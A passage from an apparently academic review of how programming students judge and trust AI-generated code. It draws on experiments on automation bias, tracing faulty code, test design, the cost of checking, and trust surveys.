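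If trouble reading the code caused the low scores, simpler code or helpful comments should have raised them. Zi and colleagues found no significant effect of either, but with 160 instances they could easily have missed an effect. Their classification of the code is also questionable. They define complex code as code with iteration, but they class the correct version of reverseWords as non-complex even though it has a for loop.

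Some students may have wanted to avoid the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Repeating an answer is much quicker than tracing a loop, especially in a study that does not count towards a grade.

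Trouble reading the code probably explains a good part of the result. Some students surely expected the code to work, but the study included no code written by a person, so it cannot show that they expected this because a machine had written it.

### How students do when nobody mentions AI

MacNeil, Denny and colleagues (2024) provide a useful baseline in *Decoding Logic Errors*. They collected responses from 964 students in a first-year C course during one lab session. Each student looked at three short functions with a single loop over an array. Each function was either correct or had one planted fault (a wrong operator, a wrong expression or a loop that ran past the end of the array). The students wrote what they thought the function was for, then listed any errors. The instructions said there might be none and did not present the code as AI-generated.

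When a function had a fault, the students found it 34.5% of the time, with rates ranging from 28% to 46% across the nine faulty functions. They were right about 92.8% of the correct functions. MacNeil and colleagues suggest that students may become complacent when most of the code is right.

The 92.8% is too high because the researchers counted a blank answer as "no bugs". On the correct functions, 483 of the 700 answers were blank. Without these, students were right in 166 of 217 cases, or 76%. The researchers found no significant difference in blanks between correct and faulty functions, so many of the failures on faulty code were probably blanks too. A student who left a blank could have searched carefully and found nothing, or skipped the question.

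Even with this problem, the study shows that many beginners miss a single fault in a short function when no AI is involved. A teacher whose students miss two thirds of the bugs in AI code therefore cannot attribute all of those misses to the AI. The similarity between 34.5% and Zi and colleagues' 32.5% is not meaningful, because naming a fault and predicting three outputs are different tasks.

Experiments that changed who people believed had written the code also give little support to automation bias, although most participants were not beginners. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people the same faulty Java code from Copilot and told a random half where it came from. Those who knew did better at checking and repairing it, and reported a higher workload. Twelve of the 28 had just finished a first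 Java course, but the group averaged 5.5 years of programming in any language.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labeling the author as a human or an AI had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. This fits the idea that people accept faulty code because it is hard to read.

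Asking people whether AI authorship matters to them is less reliable. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with developers, one participant said that human-written code was usually easier to understand and gave an example from the experiment, but a model had written that code too.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To distinguish trouble reading code from misplaced expectations, a researcher needs to know whether each student can trace the code without a description. The following function has the same structure as the faulty reverseWords but uses only loops, a minus sign and sorting.

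```
def f(numbers):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        numbers[i] = -numbers[i]
    numbers.sort()
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        numbers[i] = -numbers[i]
    return numbers
```

Suppose the description says to change the sign of every number and then sort them from smallest to largest. For 3, 1, 2 the right result is −3, −2, −1, but the function returns 3, 2, 1. Half of the students would see the function with the description and half without it. They would then switch conditions for a second function of the same difficulty, so that nobody sees the same code twice. With several such pairs, a researcher could sort the students' answers like this:

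| Code alone | Code with a description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The student can trace the code and does so |
| Right | The description's answer | The student can trace, but expected the code to work or saved the effort |
| Wrong | The description's answer | The student cannot trace and fell back on the description |
| Wrong | Another wrong answer | The student tried to trace and failed |

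To test whether believing an AI wrote the code affects the answers, the researcher would also tell a random half of the students that an AI assistant wrote it and the other half that a classmate did. If automation bias is involved, students who can trace code should give the answer the description implies more often under the AI label. If they give that answer equally often under both labels, they probably expect any code to match its description.

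This comparison requires many students. Suppose the share of description answers is 50% under the AI label and 35% under the classmate label. The researcher would need about 170 independent answers for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several answers from one student provide less information than the same number from different students, so a single class will rarely be enough.

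### Why wrong exam answers and submissions are not enough

A possibly simpler test is to give students a wrong answer during real work and count how many use it. In *AI chatbots in programming education*, Akçapınar and Sidan (2024) had students take the same programming exam with and without an AI assistant. On one question, the assistant gave 36 students a wrong answer. Thirty-three of them (92%) answered wrongly, and 22 had pasted in the assistant's reply. The other three ignored it and answered correctly.

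The 22 who pasted the reply clearly relied on it too much. The other 11 wrong answers are harder to interpret, because those students might have got the question wrong anyway. Their first attempts, made without the assistant, could help explain these errors. A student who was right alone and wrong with the assistant was probably misled, but one who was wrong both times may never have known the answer.

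*papers 2026 08* (2026), an annotated bibliography that includes research on programming education, reports that 45 students took the 13-question exam. This question was a deliberate trick about type conversion that the model was known to get wrong, so the 92% does not estimate how often students accept wrong answers in general. The average exam score rose from 48 to 74 with the assistant, so students had little reason to expect a bad answer, although some of that increase may come from seeing the questions twice.

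Park, Park and Lim (2025), in *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code*, studied more advanced students, 61 members of an undergraduate security class who had all programmed for at least two years. The students used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest insecure code. The code ran without errors, so running it did not expose the problem. About half had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, yet more than 95% submitted the insecure code.

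So students can distrust AI code in general and still miss what is wrong with the code in front of them. The three who avoided the flaw in the first task had all expressed distrust, so suspicion may help. But two of them had asked the assistant for a secure method, and only one rejected an insecure method it had suggested. The assistant also gave the class no secure code for comparison, so the study cannot show whether suspicious students would also have rejected good code.

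### Building a test for a class

A class test should include both correct and faulty code, because a test with only faulty code can't measure how often students reject correct code. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students to accept or reject four physics solutions from GPT-5.1, two correct and two wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the correct ones.

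About ten programs is a sensible length for the test. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) used ten items after people in a pilot began to lose attention beyond that. If five programs are right and five are faulty, a student who accepts everything scores 50%. The teacher should not tell students the proportion, and could vary it between versions of the test, because students look for patterns. One student in Zi and colleagues' study had code that crashed on all three inputs but answered ERROR for only one, because it "felt wrong to put error for every single one."

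The programs should use only constructs the course has taught. The teacher can check that students understand these constructs with a few short questions at the end, such as what a particular loop or string operation does on its own. If a student gets one wrong, the teacher can leave out that student's answers to any program that uses that construct. The descriptions should be in plain language with at least one example of input and output, since every student in Zi and colleagues' study found the examples useful.

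The faults should be near-miss bugs, which are small faults in code that runs and is otherwise close to correct. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs like this as a teaching exercise. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a line meant to check whether a list contains two numbers that are close together. The line skips any pair with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. It therefore finds no close pair in the list 3, 3, even though the two numbers are equal. A teacher who used this fault would have to include a list with a repeated number, because the fault has no effect on most other lists.

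It is best to leave comments out of the code unless the teacher wants to study their effect. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) found that comments affected whether 173 programmers adopted AI-generated JavaScript, regardless of expertise. Kaufman and Murali found that poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

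For each program, the teacher can ask these questions in order:

1. Does the code do what the description asks, yes or no?
2. How confident are you, from 1 to 5?
3. What will the code return for these two inputs?
4. If the code is wrong, which line is at fault, and why?

Students answer the yes-or-no question before predicting the output because predicting makes them trace the code, which they might not do otherwise. Even so, they know they are being tested, and MacNeil and colleagues point out that students asked to look for errors probably find more than they would in ordinary work.

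The question about the faulty line identifies students who are right by accident. One student in MacNeil and colleagues' study suggested starting a loop at 1 instead of 0 and replacing `count++` with `count = count + 1`. Neither change fixed the bug, but the student would have answered a yes-or-no question correctly. Every question should require an answer, because blank responses make that study's results hard to interpret.

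The answers give several separate scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Share of right programs accepted and share of faulty programs accepted | Together, discrimination (d′) and general readiness to accept |
| Share of outputs predicted correctly for faulty programs | Ability to trace code |
| Share of outputs for faulty programs that match the description instead | How often the student answers from the description |
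| Average confidence when right and when wrong | Whether the student knows when an answer is doubtful |

A student's confidence is often less informative than a teacher would hope. The 86 Python programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accurately judged 74% of correct items and 49% of incorrect ones, but reported confidence of about 4 out of 5 on both. But when a beginner copies an answer from the description, low confidence suggests a guess, while high confidence suggests that they expected the code to work, particularly if they can trace similar code without a description.

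Students should take the test without an AI or a way to run the code, since either could supply the answers, though beginners don't always rely on a chatbot when they have one. In a 2025 study by Elmira Adeeb and Kasia Muldner, summarised in *papers 2026 08*, 21 novices predicted the output of for loops with ChatGPT available and worked independently much more than the researchers had expected.

Ten programs are enough to describe a class but too few to grade an individual student. A student who accepts four of the five correct programs and two of the five faulty ones has a d′ of about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.85, so they could be a good judge of code or could be guessing.

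## Why plausible code gets accepted

Most of the wrong code that an AI assistant produces looks much like correct code because of how language models generate text. A model repeatedly predicts a likely next piece of text and adds it to the text so far. Its training data includes large amounts of public code, so it tends to produce what programmers usually write in files that start the same way. The result normally has sensible variable names and correct punctuation, whether or not it solves the exercise.

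### Usual code for an unusual exercise

An inline assistant often has only the unfinished program to work from. Copilot probably suggested summing code to P8 and P11 because many short programs that read numbers in a loop add them up, although nobody examined the model to confirm this.

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, had to deal with the same tendency when they prepared an experiment. They wanted problems that Codex could solve only with a student's description, but for very common functions, such as their example `shorten_url`, a model can write working code from the name and inputs alone, whatever the description says. They tested whether Codex could solve each problem this way and changed the function names where necessary.

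This matters when a teacher sets a familiar exercise with a twist. Suppose students have to write a function called `average` that leaves out the lowest mark. A student who types only the name and the list of marks will probably get an ordinary average, which is correct code for a function with that name. The evidence from Nguyen and colleagues comes from a model first released in 2021. Current models would most likely handle the twist if they had the full instructions, but they still can't follow an instruction that the student leaves out.

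### When the request leaves something out

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when beginners describe a problem in their own words. They recruited 120 students from three American institutions who had completed CS1 but no later computing course, and gave each student eight of 48 CS1-level problems. Students saw the function's name and a few inputs with their expected outputs, but no description, because they might have copied one. The student wrote a description, Codex turned it into code, and the system ran the code and marked any failed tests. Students could then edit the description, but not the code, and try again.

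They eventually succeeded on 57% of the problems, but only 24% of their attempts produced a working program. Just 5.5% produced code with a syntax error, so roughly seven in ten attempts produced well-formed Python that failed at least one test.

Students' descriptions often left out necessary information, so code that followed them exactly would still fail. One student, for example, forgot to say that a name should be in capitals. *Substance Beats Style* (2024), an analysis of prompts from 80 beginners, concludes that missing information, rather than wording, causes most of the trouble. The prompts remained difficult for two later Llama 3.1 models. The two groups of students probably overlap, so the analysis is better evidence of the problem's cause than of how common it is.

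The 57% measures how well students can describe a problem, not how well they can judge code, because tests checked the code for them. But after the last attempt at each problem, students also said whether the code was correct and whether they would have written it themselves. The published percentages imply that about 410 of the 960 final programs failed, and that students said they would have written about 120 (29%) of the failed programs themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that wrong code can look familiar to a beginner.

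Students also had trouble learning how the tool responded to their descriptions. Seventy-two of the 120 edited a description at least once and got the same wrong code back, but students who resubmitted a description unchanged usually got a different function. In interviews, 16 students said they imagined the tool looking up keywords in something like a dictionary or database. Someone who believes this has reason to expect correct code, because a stored answer has presumably worked before. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether these students trusted the code more.

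### Unfamiliar code

For a problem that raises every number in a list to a given power, Codex often wrote this line:

```
return [i ** val for i in lst]
```

A list comprehension is a compact way to build a list without writing out a loop. Wellesley's CS1 course teaches list comprehensions and Oberlin's does not. When the generated code contained one, Wellesley students said the code was like their own in 20 of 33 cases, and Oberlin students in 9 of 24. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be chance (p ≈ 0.08).

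In one experiment, only 8% of students mentioned difficulty understanding the generated code, whereas more than half of Zi and colleagues' students reported unfamiliar features. This is probably because Zi and colleagues' students had to predict what the code would do, while students in the first experiment could rely on the tests. One student in the first experiment had seen Python's `lambda` only in passing and said that if the code had failed, "I wouldn't have known what the problem was".

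An experienced programmer treats a strange line of code as a reason to stop. Beginners see strange lines every week, in lectures and in the teacher's own examples, and most of them turn out to be correct, so unfamiliarity gives beginners little reason to suspect a fault. This is a plausible explanation for why students accept code they cannot read, but none of these studies tested it.

### Not knowing what to avoid

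Courses mostly show students programs that work. Minsky (1994) argues in *Negative Expertise* that much of what experts know is what not to do. Someone leaving a room does not consider jumping out of the window, and an expert similarly does not consider most bad ideas. Minsky points out that this knowledge is hard to study because it never shows in behaviour.

An inline assistant reveals some of what a student knows about recognizing bad ideas, because it puts them on the screen for the student to reject. P20 had this knowledge and dismissed a suggestion at a glance, but P11, who created a missing variable to make a suggested line work, apparently lacked it.

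The idea of negative expertise fits the recordings well, but there is little evidence for it. Minsky's essay was about minds in general and had no data on programmers, and Prather and colleagues applied the term to students who had already done well. A researcher could test the idea by asking students, before they see any suggestions, why several common wrong solutions fail. If negative expertise matters, their answers should predict which suggestions they reject, even among students who write code equally well.

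### A suggestion that arrives too early

A suggestion can also appear before the student has finished deciding what to write. Minsky describes a decision as the moment when a person stops considering alternatives, and an early suggestion can make that moment come sooner. Examples include P21's row of number variables and the students in Rahe and Maalej's experiment who dropped their own approach when the chatbot offered another.

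It is hard to tell from a recording whether P21 would have settled on four variables anyway. A fair test would delay suggestions for a random half of the students until they had written down a plan, then compare how many wrong suggestions each half accepted.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Researchers developed the term automation bias before AI code assistants existed, to describe pilots and other operators of automated systems who relied too readily on machines. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use it in *Automation Bias* for errors people make when they follow automated cues instead of carefully looking for information. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid does not report it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. Accepting a faulty code suggestion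 is a commission error, and forgetting to handle an empty list because the assistant never mentioned one would be an omission error.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons in response to events. Some had an automated aid that told them which button to press and when. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

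Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it, since they underestimated its accuracy. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

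In three further studies, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. The students showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulation failed to look for the contrary evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. This is a reasonable reading, but the scenarios differed from the simulation in more than how visible the evidence was, because students answering them also had no joystick to manage.

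Failed tests give beginners visible evidence that code is wrong, and they seem to reduce over-trust. The published figures from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment imply that students called only about 12% of the failing programs correct, with the failed tests marked on the screen. Without tests, students have to find the evidence themselves by trying inputs or tracing the code, and many students in Zi and colleagues' study could not trace the code. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that beginners may also trust the tool over their own judgement because they lack confidence. Automation bias in its original sense best describes students who could have found the fault but did not look, and it does little to explain why students who did look could not tell that the code was wrong.

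People may fail to check automated advice even when they know they should. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced commission errors. Having a second person in the crew didn't help either. Students who were told beforehand about the tendency to over-rely on automated aids made fewer of these errors, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they still followed many wrong instructions.

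### Do programmers look at generated code less?

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, used an eye tracker to study 21 students, ranging from first-years in CS1 to fourth-years who had worked as programmers. Each spent 20 minutes on a Minesweeper game in Python with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, the student typed for half the time and watched and advised for the other half. The eye tracker recorded fixations, which are brief pauses of the eye, on each token (a single word or symbol of code), and gave usable data for 15 students.

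| Average per token | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total looking time (milliseconds) | 585 | 696 | 664 |

Students looked at each token for 16% less time with Copilot than when they typed with a partner, and 12% less than when they watched. Some of this difference may be due to the amount of code, since more code leaves less time to look at each part. In equal time, students produced an average of 19 lines with Copilot, 11 when typing with a partner and 15 when watching. The comparison also covers whole sessions, not just the moments when students were deciding whether to accept a suggestion. Al Madi saw some participants accept suggestions with little or no inspection, which is more direct evidence, but gives no count.

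The code's appearance gave students little reason to check it more closely. Five programmers who did not know where the code came from rated its readability from 0 to 4. Code from the Copilot sessions averaged 2.1, and code from the two kinds of partner session averaged 2.1 and 2.4. The differences were not significant. The Copilot code also departed less often from Python's style guide, with 0.21 departures per line compared with 0.54 when students typed with a partner, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

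### Do they question a machine less than a partner?

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared pair programming with Copilot use at Saarland University. The 19 participants were near the end of a bachelor's degree or early in a master's, so they were well past the beginner stage. Twelve worked in pairs, and seven worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud. All had 45 minutes to add missing functions to a password manager.

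Welter and colleagues looked for episodes in which a programmer tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and classified how each one ended. In some, the programmer accepted an answer without fully understanding it, sometimes with a remark like "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The share of episodes that ended this way was more than twice as high with Copilot as when programmers worked in pairs. The researchers conclude that programmers scrutinise Copilot's suggestions less than a partner's.

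Copilot users took things on trust in more than twice the share of their episodes, but they averaged only 18 episodes per session, while pairs averaged 35. A Copilot user therefore took things on trust about as often per session as a pair did, or somewhat more often. The clearer difference is that pairs had many more exchanges of other kinds, including short questions that a partner could answer quickly. This version of Copilot had no chat, so its users had no easy way to ask such questions. In addition, one person classified the episodes, and four others checked only a sample. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people question a machine less because it is a machine.

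In the same study, an unrequested suggestion also taught participants something. Most Copilot users had never worked with the project's database library and forgot the "commit" statement that saves a change. After Copilot suggested the statement in one function, participants understood its purpose and realised that every other function that changed the database needed it too.

### What happens after the tool makes a mistake

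*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three experiments in which students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

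A student who pastes an error message into a chat assistant typically gets an apology, an explanation of the error and a new program. If these explanations work as they did in the experiments, students may lose little trust in the chatbot after a wrong answer. But the experiments concern explanations of why an aid might err in general, not apologies or explanations of a particular error. A chatbot's explanation also comes from the model that made the mistake and may itself be wrong, so applying the results to chat assistants is a guess. If they do apply, a lesson on why language models make mistakes could make students trust them more, which a teacher might not intend.

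### When not checking is reasonable

Students may also skip a check because it isn't worth the time. Suppose checking a piece of code takes c minutes. The code is wrong with probability p, the student spots the fault with probability d if there is one, and an unnoticed fault costs L minutes later. A student who does not check loses p × L minutes on average. A student who checks spends c minutes and still loses L minutes if the code is wrong and the check misses the fault, for an average of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore saves time when

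p × d × L > c.

The table uses invented numbers, with c = 4 minutes and L = 20.

| Chance of spotting a fault (d) | Checking saves time if the chance of wrong code (p) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.2 or less | Never |

Checking code from the same tool for the same exercise can be worthwhile for a good reader of code but not for a poor one, who probably also needs longer to do it. With d = 0.3, a check that takes six minutes or more never saves time, even if the code is certain to be wrong. One student in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues reasoned similarly, saying that understanding the code "takes more time than me just trying to reword what I said".

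False alarms make checking even less attractive. If the student with d = 0.3 also rejects one correct program in five and wastes ten minutes each time, the threshold rises from 67% to 75%.

Running the code may take only seconds, unlike reading it. A check this quick is worthwhile at almost any error rate, provided that the inputs can expose the fault. Many of Rahe and Maalej's students did a check of this kind when they submitted the chatbot's code to see whether it passed.

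With real error rates, the result depends heavily on who writes the prompt. When students wrote their own prompts in Pădurean and colleagues' course, the first reply failed in about 48% of sessions. At that rate, with the invented values of c and L, the student with d = 0.9 should check and the student with d = 0.3 should not. When Lepp and Kaimre pasted in complete exercise texts, only 2 of 30 programs failed seriously. Even a perfect checker would then save an average of only 1.3 minutes for every four minutes of checking.

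The calculation leaves out what students learn by checking, which for a beginner is often the main reason to do it. Suppose that 30% of the code is wrong and that practice raises a student's d steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over 20 checks. The student loses about eight minutes in total during those checks. Each later check saves 1.4 minutes, so about six more make up the loss. Nobody has measured how fast beginners improve, and the gain could be much slower. But a student who considers only the current exercise will never start checking, so their d will stay at 0.3.

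More accurate tools make the habit of checking harder to keep up, because students find fewer faults when p is lower. At an error rate of 2 in 30, a student with d = 0.3 would find a fault about once in 50 checks, and a student with d = 0.9 about once in 17. The aid in Skitka's simulation gave correct instructions about as often as those chatbots gave working programs, and students followed roughly two thirds of its wrong instructions. They could have checked each instruction by looking at a gauge or the map, so the time a check takes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

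## What students say about their trust, and how far to believe it

Skitka could show that students underrated the automated aid because the students estimated its accuracy as a percentage and Skitka knew the true figure. Most surveys of programming students have neither number. Students rate how far they agree with general statements about AI tools, and researchers average the ratings into a trust score.

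Several studies ask students to rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Trust in Generative AI among Students* (Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues, 2023) adapted these statements from Moritz Körber's questionnaire on trust in automation. One is "Overall, I trust the AI system I use". Another, which comes closest to over-trust, is about believing the output without knowing for certain that it is correct. Agreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody checks everything and it is reasonable to believe an unchecked answer from a tool that is nearly always right.

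A trust score therefore measures over-trust only when compared with an accuracy figure. Suppose two students both rate their trust at 4. One pastes complete exercise texts into a current chatbot, as Lepp and Kaimre did, and nearly always gets working code. The other writes the requests unaided, as the students in Pădurean and colleagues' study did, and often gets code that fails. The first student's trust is probably about right, and the second's is probably too high.

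### Who reports more trust

Amoozadeh and colleagues surveyed 253 students at the University of Houston and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. About 47% reported trust in AI tools, 36% were neutral and 16% reported distrust. The average score was 3.07, close to neutral. Of the 216 students who had used the tools, 45 agreed that they believe the output even when they are unsure of it, and 103 disagreed.

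In Houston, students in the second programming course averaged 3.23 on trust, while those in an operating systems course, usually taken at least a year later, averaged 2.95. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of 410 computing students at 23 institutions, found that high school students reported more trust, while students in higher education more often reported worry and scepticism. Less advanced students seem to trust the tools more, but neither survey followed the same people over time, and some of the most trusting students may have dropped out before they reached operating systems. Across Amoozadeh's two universities, trust did not correlate with years of programming experience.

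The survey ended with an optional question about how students felt about AI in programming. Amoozadeh and colleagues report that 38 answers, about half, expressed distrust. That share is correct if 73 students answered, as stated in the paper's methods section, but it falls to a third if 73 answers came from Houston and another 41 from Kanpur, as stated in the results section. Many students who found the tools helpful also distrusted them, and one wrote, "I never 100% trust the code it gives me". A student could write that whether they check every line or almost none.

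*Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey in autumn 2025 with 202 students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. The average score was 3.11, and about half of the students again rejected the statement about believing uncertain output. The two surveys covered different countries, which could hide a real change in trust. But the tools had improved a great deal since the first survey, so one might have expected a higher score, and a score of 3.1 can't have reflected the same calibration both times.

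The two surveys also differ on gender. Women in Houston trusted the tools more than men did (3.31 against 3.07), while Saudi women trusted them much less than Saudi men (2.54 against 3.42). The researchers found no clear difference in Kanpur, Kuwait or Jordan, so a teacher can't guess a student's trust from gender.

### When trust rises during a course

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in 71 students on an advanced software engineering course, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot. The students responded to the six statements, reworded for Copilot, before and after an 80-minute lecture, and again after a 10-day project in which each student used Copilot to add a feature to a large Python program. In the lecture, the instructor explained the basics of language models, demonstrated Copilot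 and pointed out some of its wrong answers.

| Statement, shortened | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
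| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Average of the six | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

The average rose by 0.45, but nearly half of that came from the statement about knowing what Copilot will do next time. The three statements most directly about trust or belief (the first, fourth and last) rose by only 0.15 on average, and none of them changed significantly at either step. Students clearly came to find Copilot more predictable and capable, and to like using it more.

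Shah and colleagues also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49% said it had risen and 17% that it had fallen. After the project, the figures were 39% and 37%. In their comments, 37% of students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, because they had to do part of the task themselves when Copilot could not. More than half of those whose trust had fallen wrote this, but so did 29% of those whose trust had risen.

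The rise in trust was an improvement only if students had started with too little. Many probably had no good basis for their first answers, since they had never used Copilot, and the project showed them both successes and failures. Comments like "it can't handle the edge cases" suggest that some students learned where the tool fails, which is better evidence of calibration than a change in the score. But the study did not examine which suggestions students accepted or how often Copilot was right, so it can't show whether the rise was an improvement.

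The jump in how predictable students found Copilot is the most doubtful part. It came after about ten minutes on how language models work, and students may only have felt that they could predict Copilot. A teacher could test this by asking students which of ten new tasks Copilot will solve, then running it on those tasks. The lecture may also have raised trust without good reason, as explanations did in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. Shah and colleagues had no comparison group, and they note that an instructor who demonstrates a tool may seem to endorse it.

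### Trust compared with known accuracy

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) asked 432 students in computing courses at the University of Florida to work out what 14 short pieces of Python code would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to each, with reasons. The researchers knew how accurate the chatbot was because they had written its recommendations and deliberately made six of them misleading.

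On average, students gave the chatbot's recommended answer in 86% of the misleading cases and 98% of the correct ones. They accepted correct recommendations or rejected misleading ones 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a student who accepted everything. Afterwards, students rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.0 out of 7 on average, which looks high given that six of its 14 recommendations were wrong.

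Students who reported more trust in the chatbot handled its recommendations worse (correlation −0.42). Each extra point of trust went with a drop of 3.65 percentage points in the share of recommendations handled properly, or about half a problem out of 14. Trust may have made students careless, but the effect could also run the other way, because students rated their trust after the task and those who had noticed the chatbot's mistakes had a reason to give a lower rating.

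An earlier pilot with 50 students, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It also measured general trust in AI before the task and found no significant correlation with over-reliance. Trust in the chatbot after the task did correlate with over-reliance (0.44). A true correlation of 0.2 could easily have gone undetected in a pilot this small, but *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI. A survey of general trust at the start of term is therefore unlikely to identify the students who will accept wrong code.

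### Trust, heavy use and less reflection

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. They asked about the students' trust in AI, how routinely they used it, and how they thought about their work across whole courses. Their statistical model links trust to use, and use to reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

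The links are measured in standard deviations, which show how widely students' answers vary. Students one standard deviation higher in trust reported 0.64 more use. Students one standard deviation higher in use reported 0.66 less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand. These are large differences for a survey, especially for reflection. But some of the published figures contain errors. The 95% interval for the −0.21 runs from +0.09 to +0.34, probably because the minus signs are missing, and the combined effect of trust on reflection (−0.39) lies outside its own interval.

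Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that a one-time survey shows association, not causation, although they write of trust "affecting" reflection. In a simplified version of their model, where trust leads to use and use reduces reflection, the correlation between trust and reflection should be the product of the two links, 0.64 × −0.66, or about −0.42. The product would be the same if students who seldom reflect used AI more often and frequent use then made them trust it, so the survey answers fit both explanations equally well. A heavy workload could also increase use and leave less time for reflection. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same students over time or change how much AI they use.

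Students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers reported using AI more and reflecting less. Choudhuri and colleagues describe these students as particularly susceptible. However, the researchers tested only whether these students use AI more, not whether the same amount of use affects them more than it affects other students.

This does not necessarily contradict the observations by Prather and colleagues, in which the struggling students came away with an illusion of competence. Confidence with computers is different from skill at programming, and a weak programmer can be very comfortable with new software. The two studies also measured different things, and a student who reflects little can still solve a short exercise easily. Self-rated programming skill is not a reliable guide either. In the pilot by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their programming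 knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), but in the larger study, with the same kind of task, the correlation was −0.04.

### When confidence and results differ

The best-known case of misplaced confidence comes from an experiment with Codex, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Two thirds were undergraduates, and most of the others were graduate students or professionals. The researchers randomly chose 33 to have access to an AI assistant, while the other 14 worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

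This is stronger evidence than a trust score because the researchers could check the belief against the code. But it is about people's confidence in their own work, which may not come from trust in the assistant, and the comparison group was small.

The size of the effect is probably weak evidence about current tools. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, in the C language, in which people with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs. It also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%.

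Students can also sound more distrustful than they act, as many of the security students in the study by Park and colleagues did. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence but relied on it heavily, partly because they found asking it socially easier than asking a person.

A classroom exercise at Saarland University shows how hard it can be to compare beliefs with results. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (Wyrich, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes a seminar that 13 students completed. In one session, half of the class wrote a program with Copilot and half without it, and then the groups swapped for a second program.

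| Group | First task completed | Second task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Started without AI | 71% (without AI) | 60% (with AI) |
| Started with AI | 50% (with AI) | 13% (without AI) |

On the first task, the group without AI completed more, yet every student in both groups said that Copilot had made the task easier or would have. The paper's text reports this as a belief that they would be more productive, but the question in its table is about ease, and a task can feel easier and still take longer.

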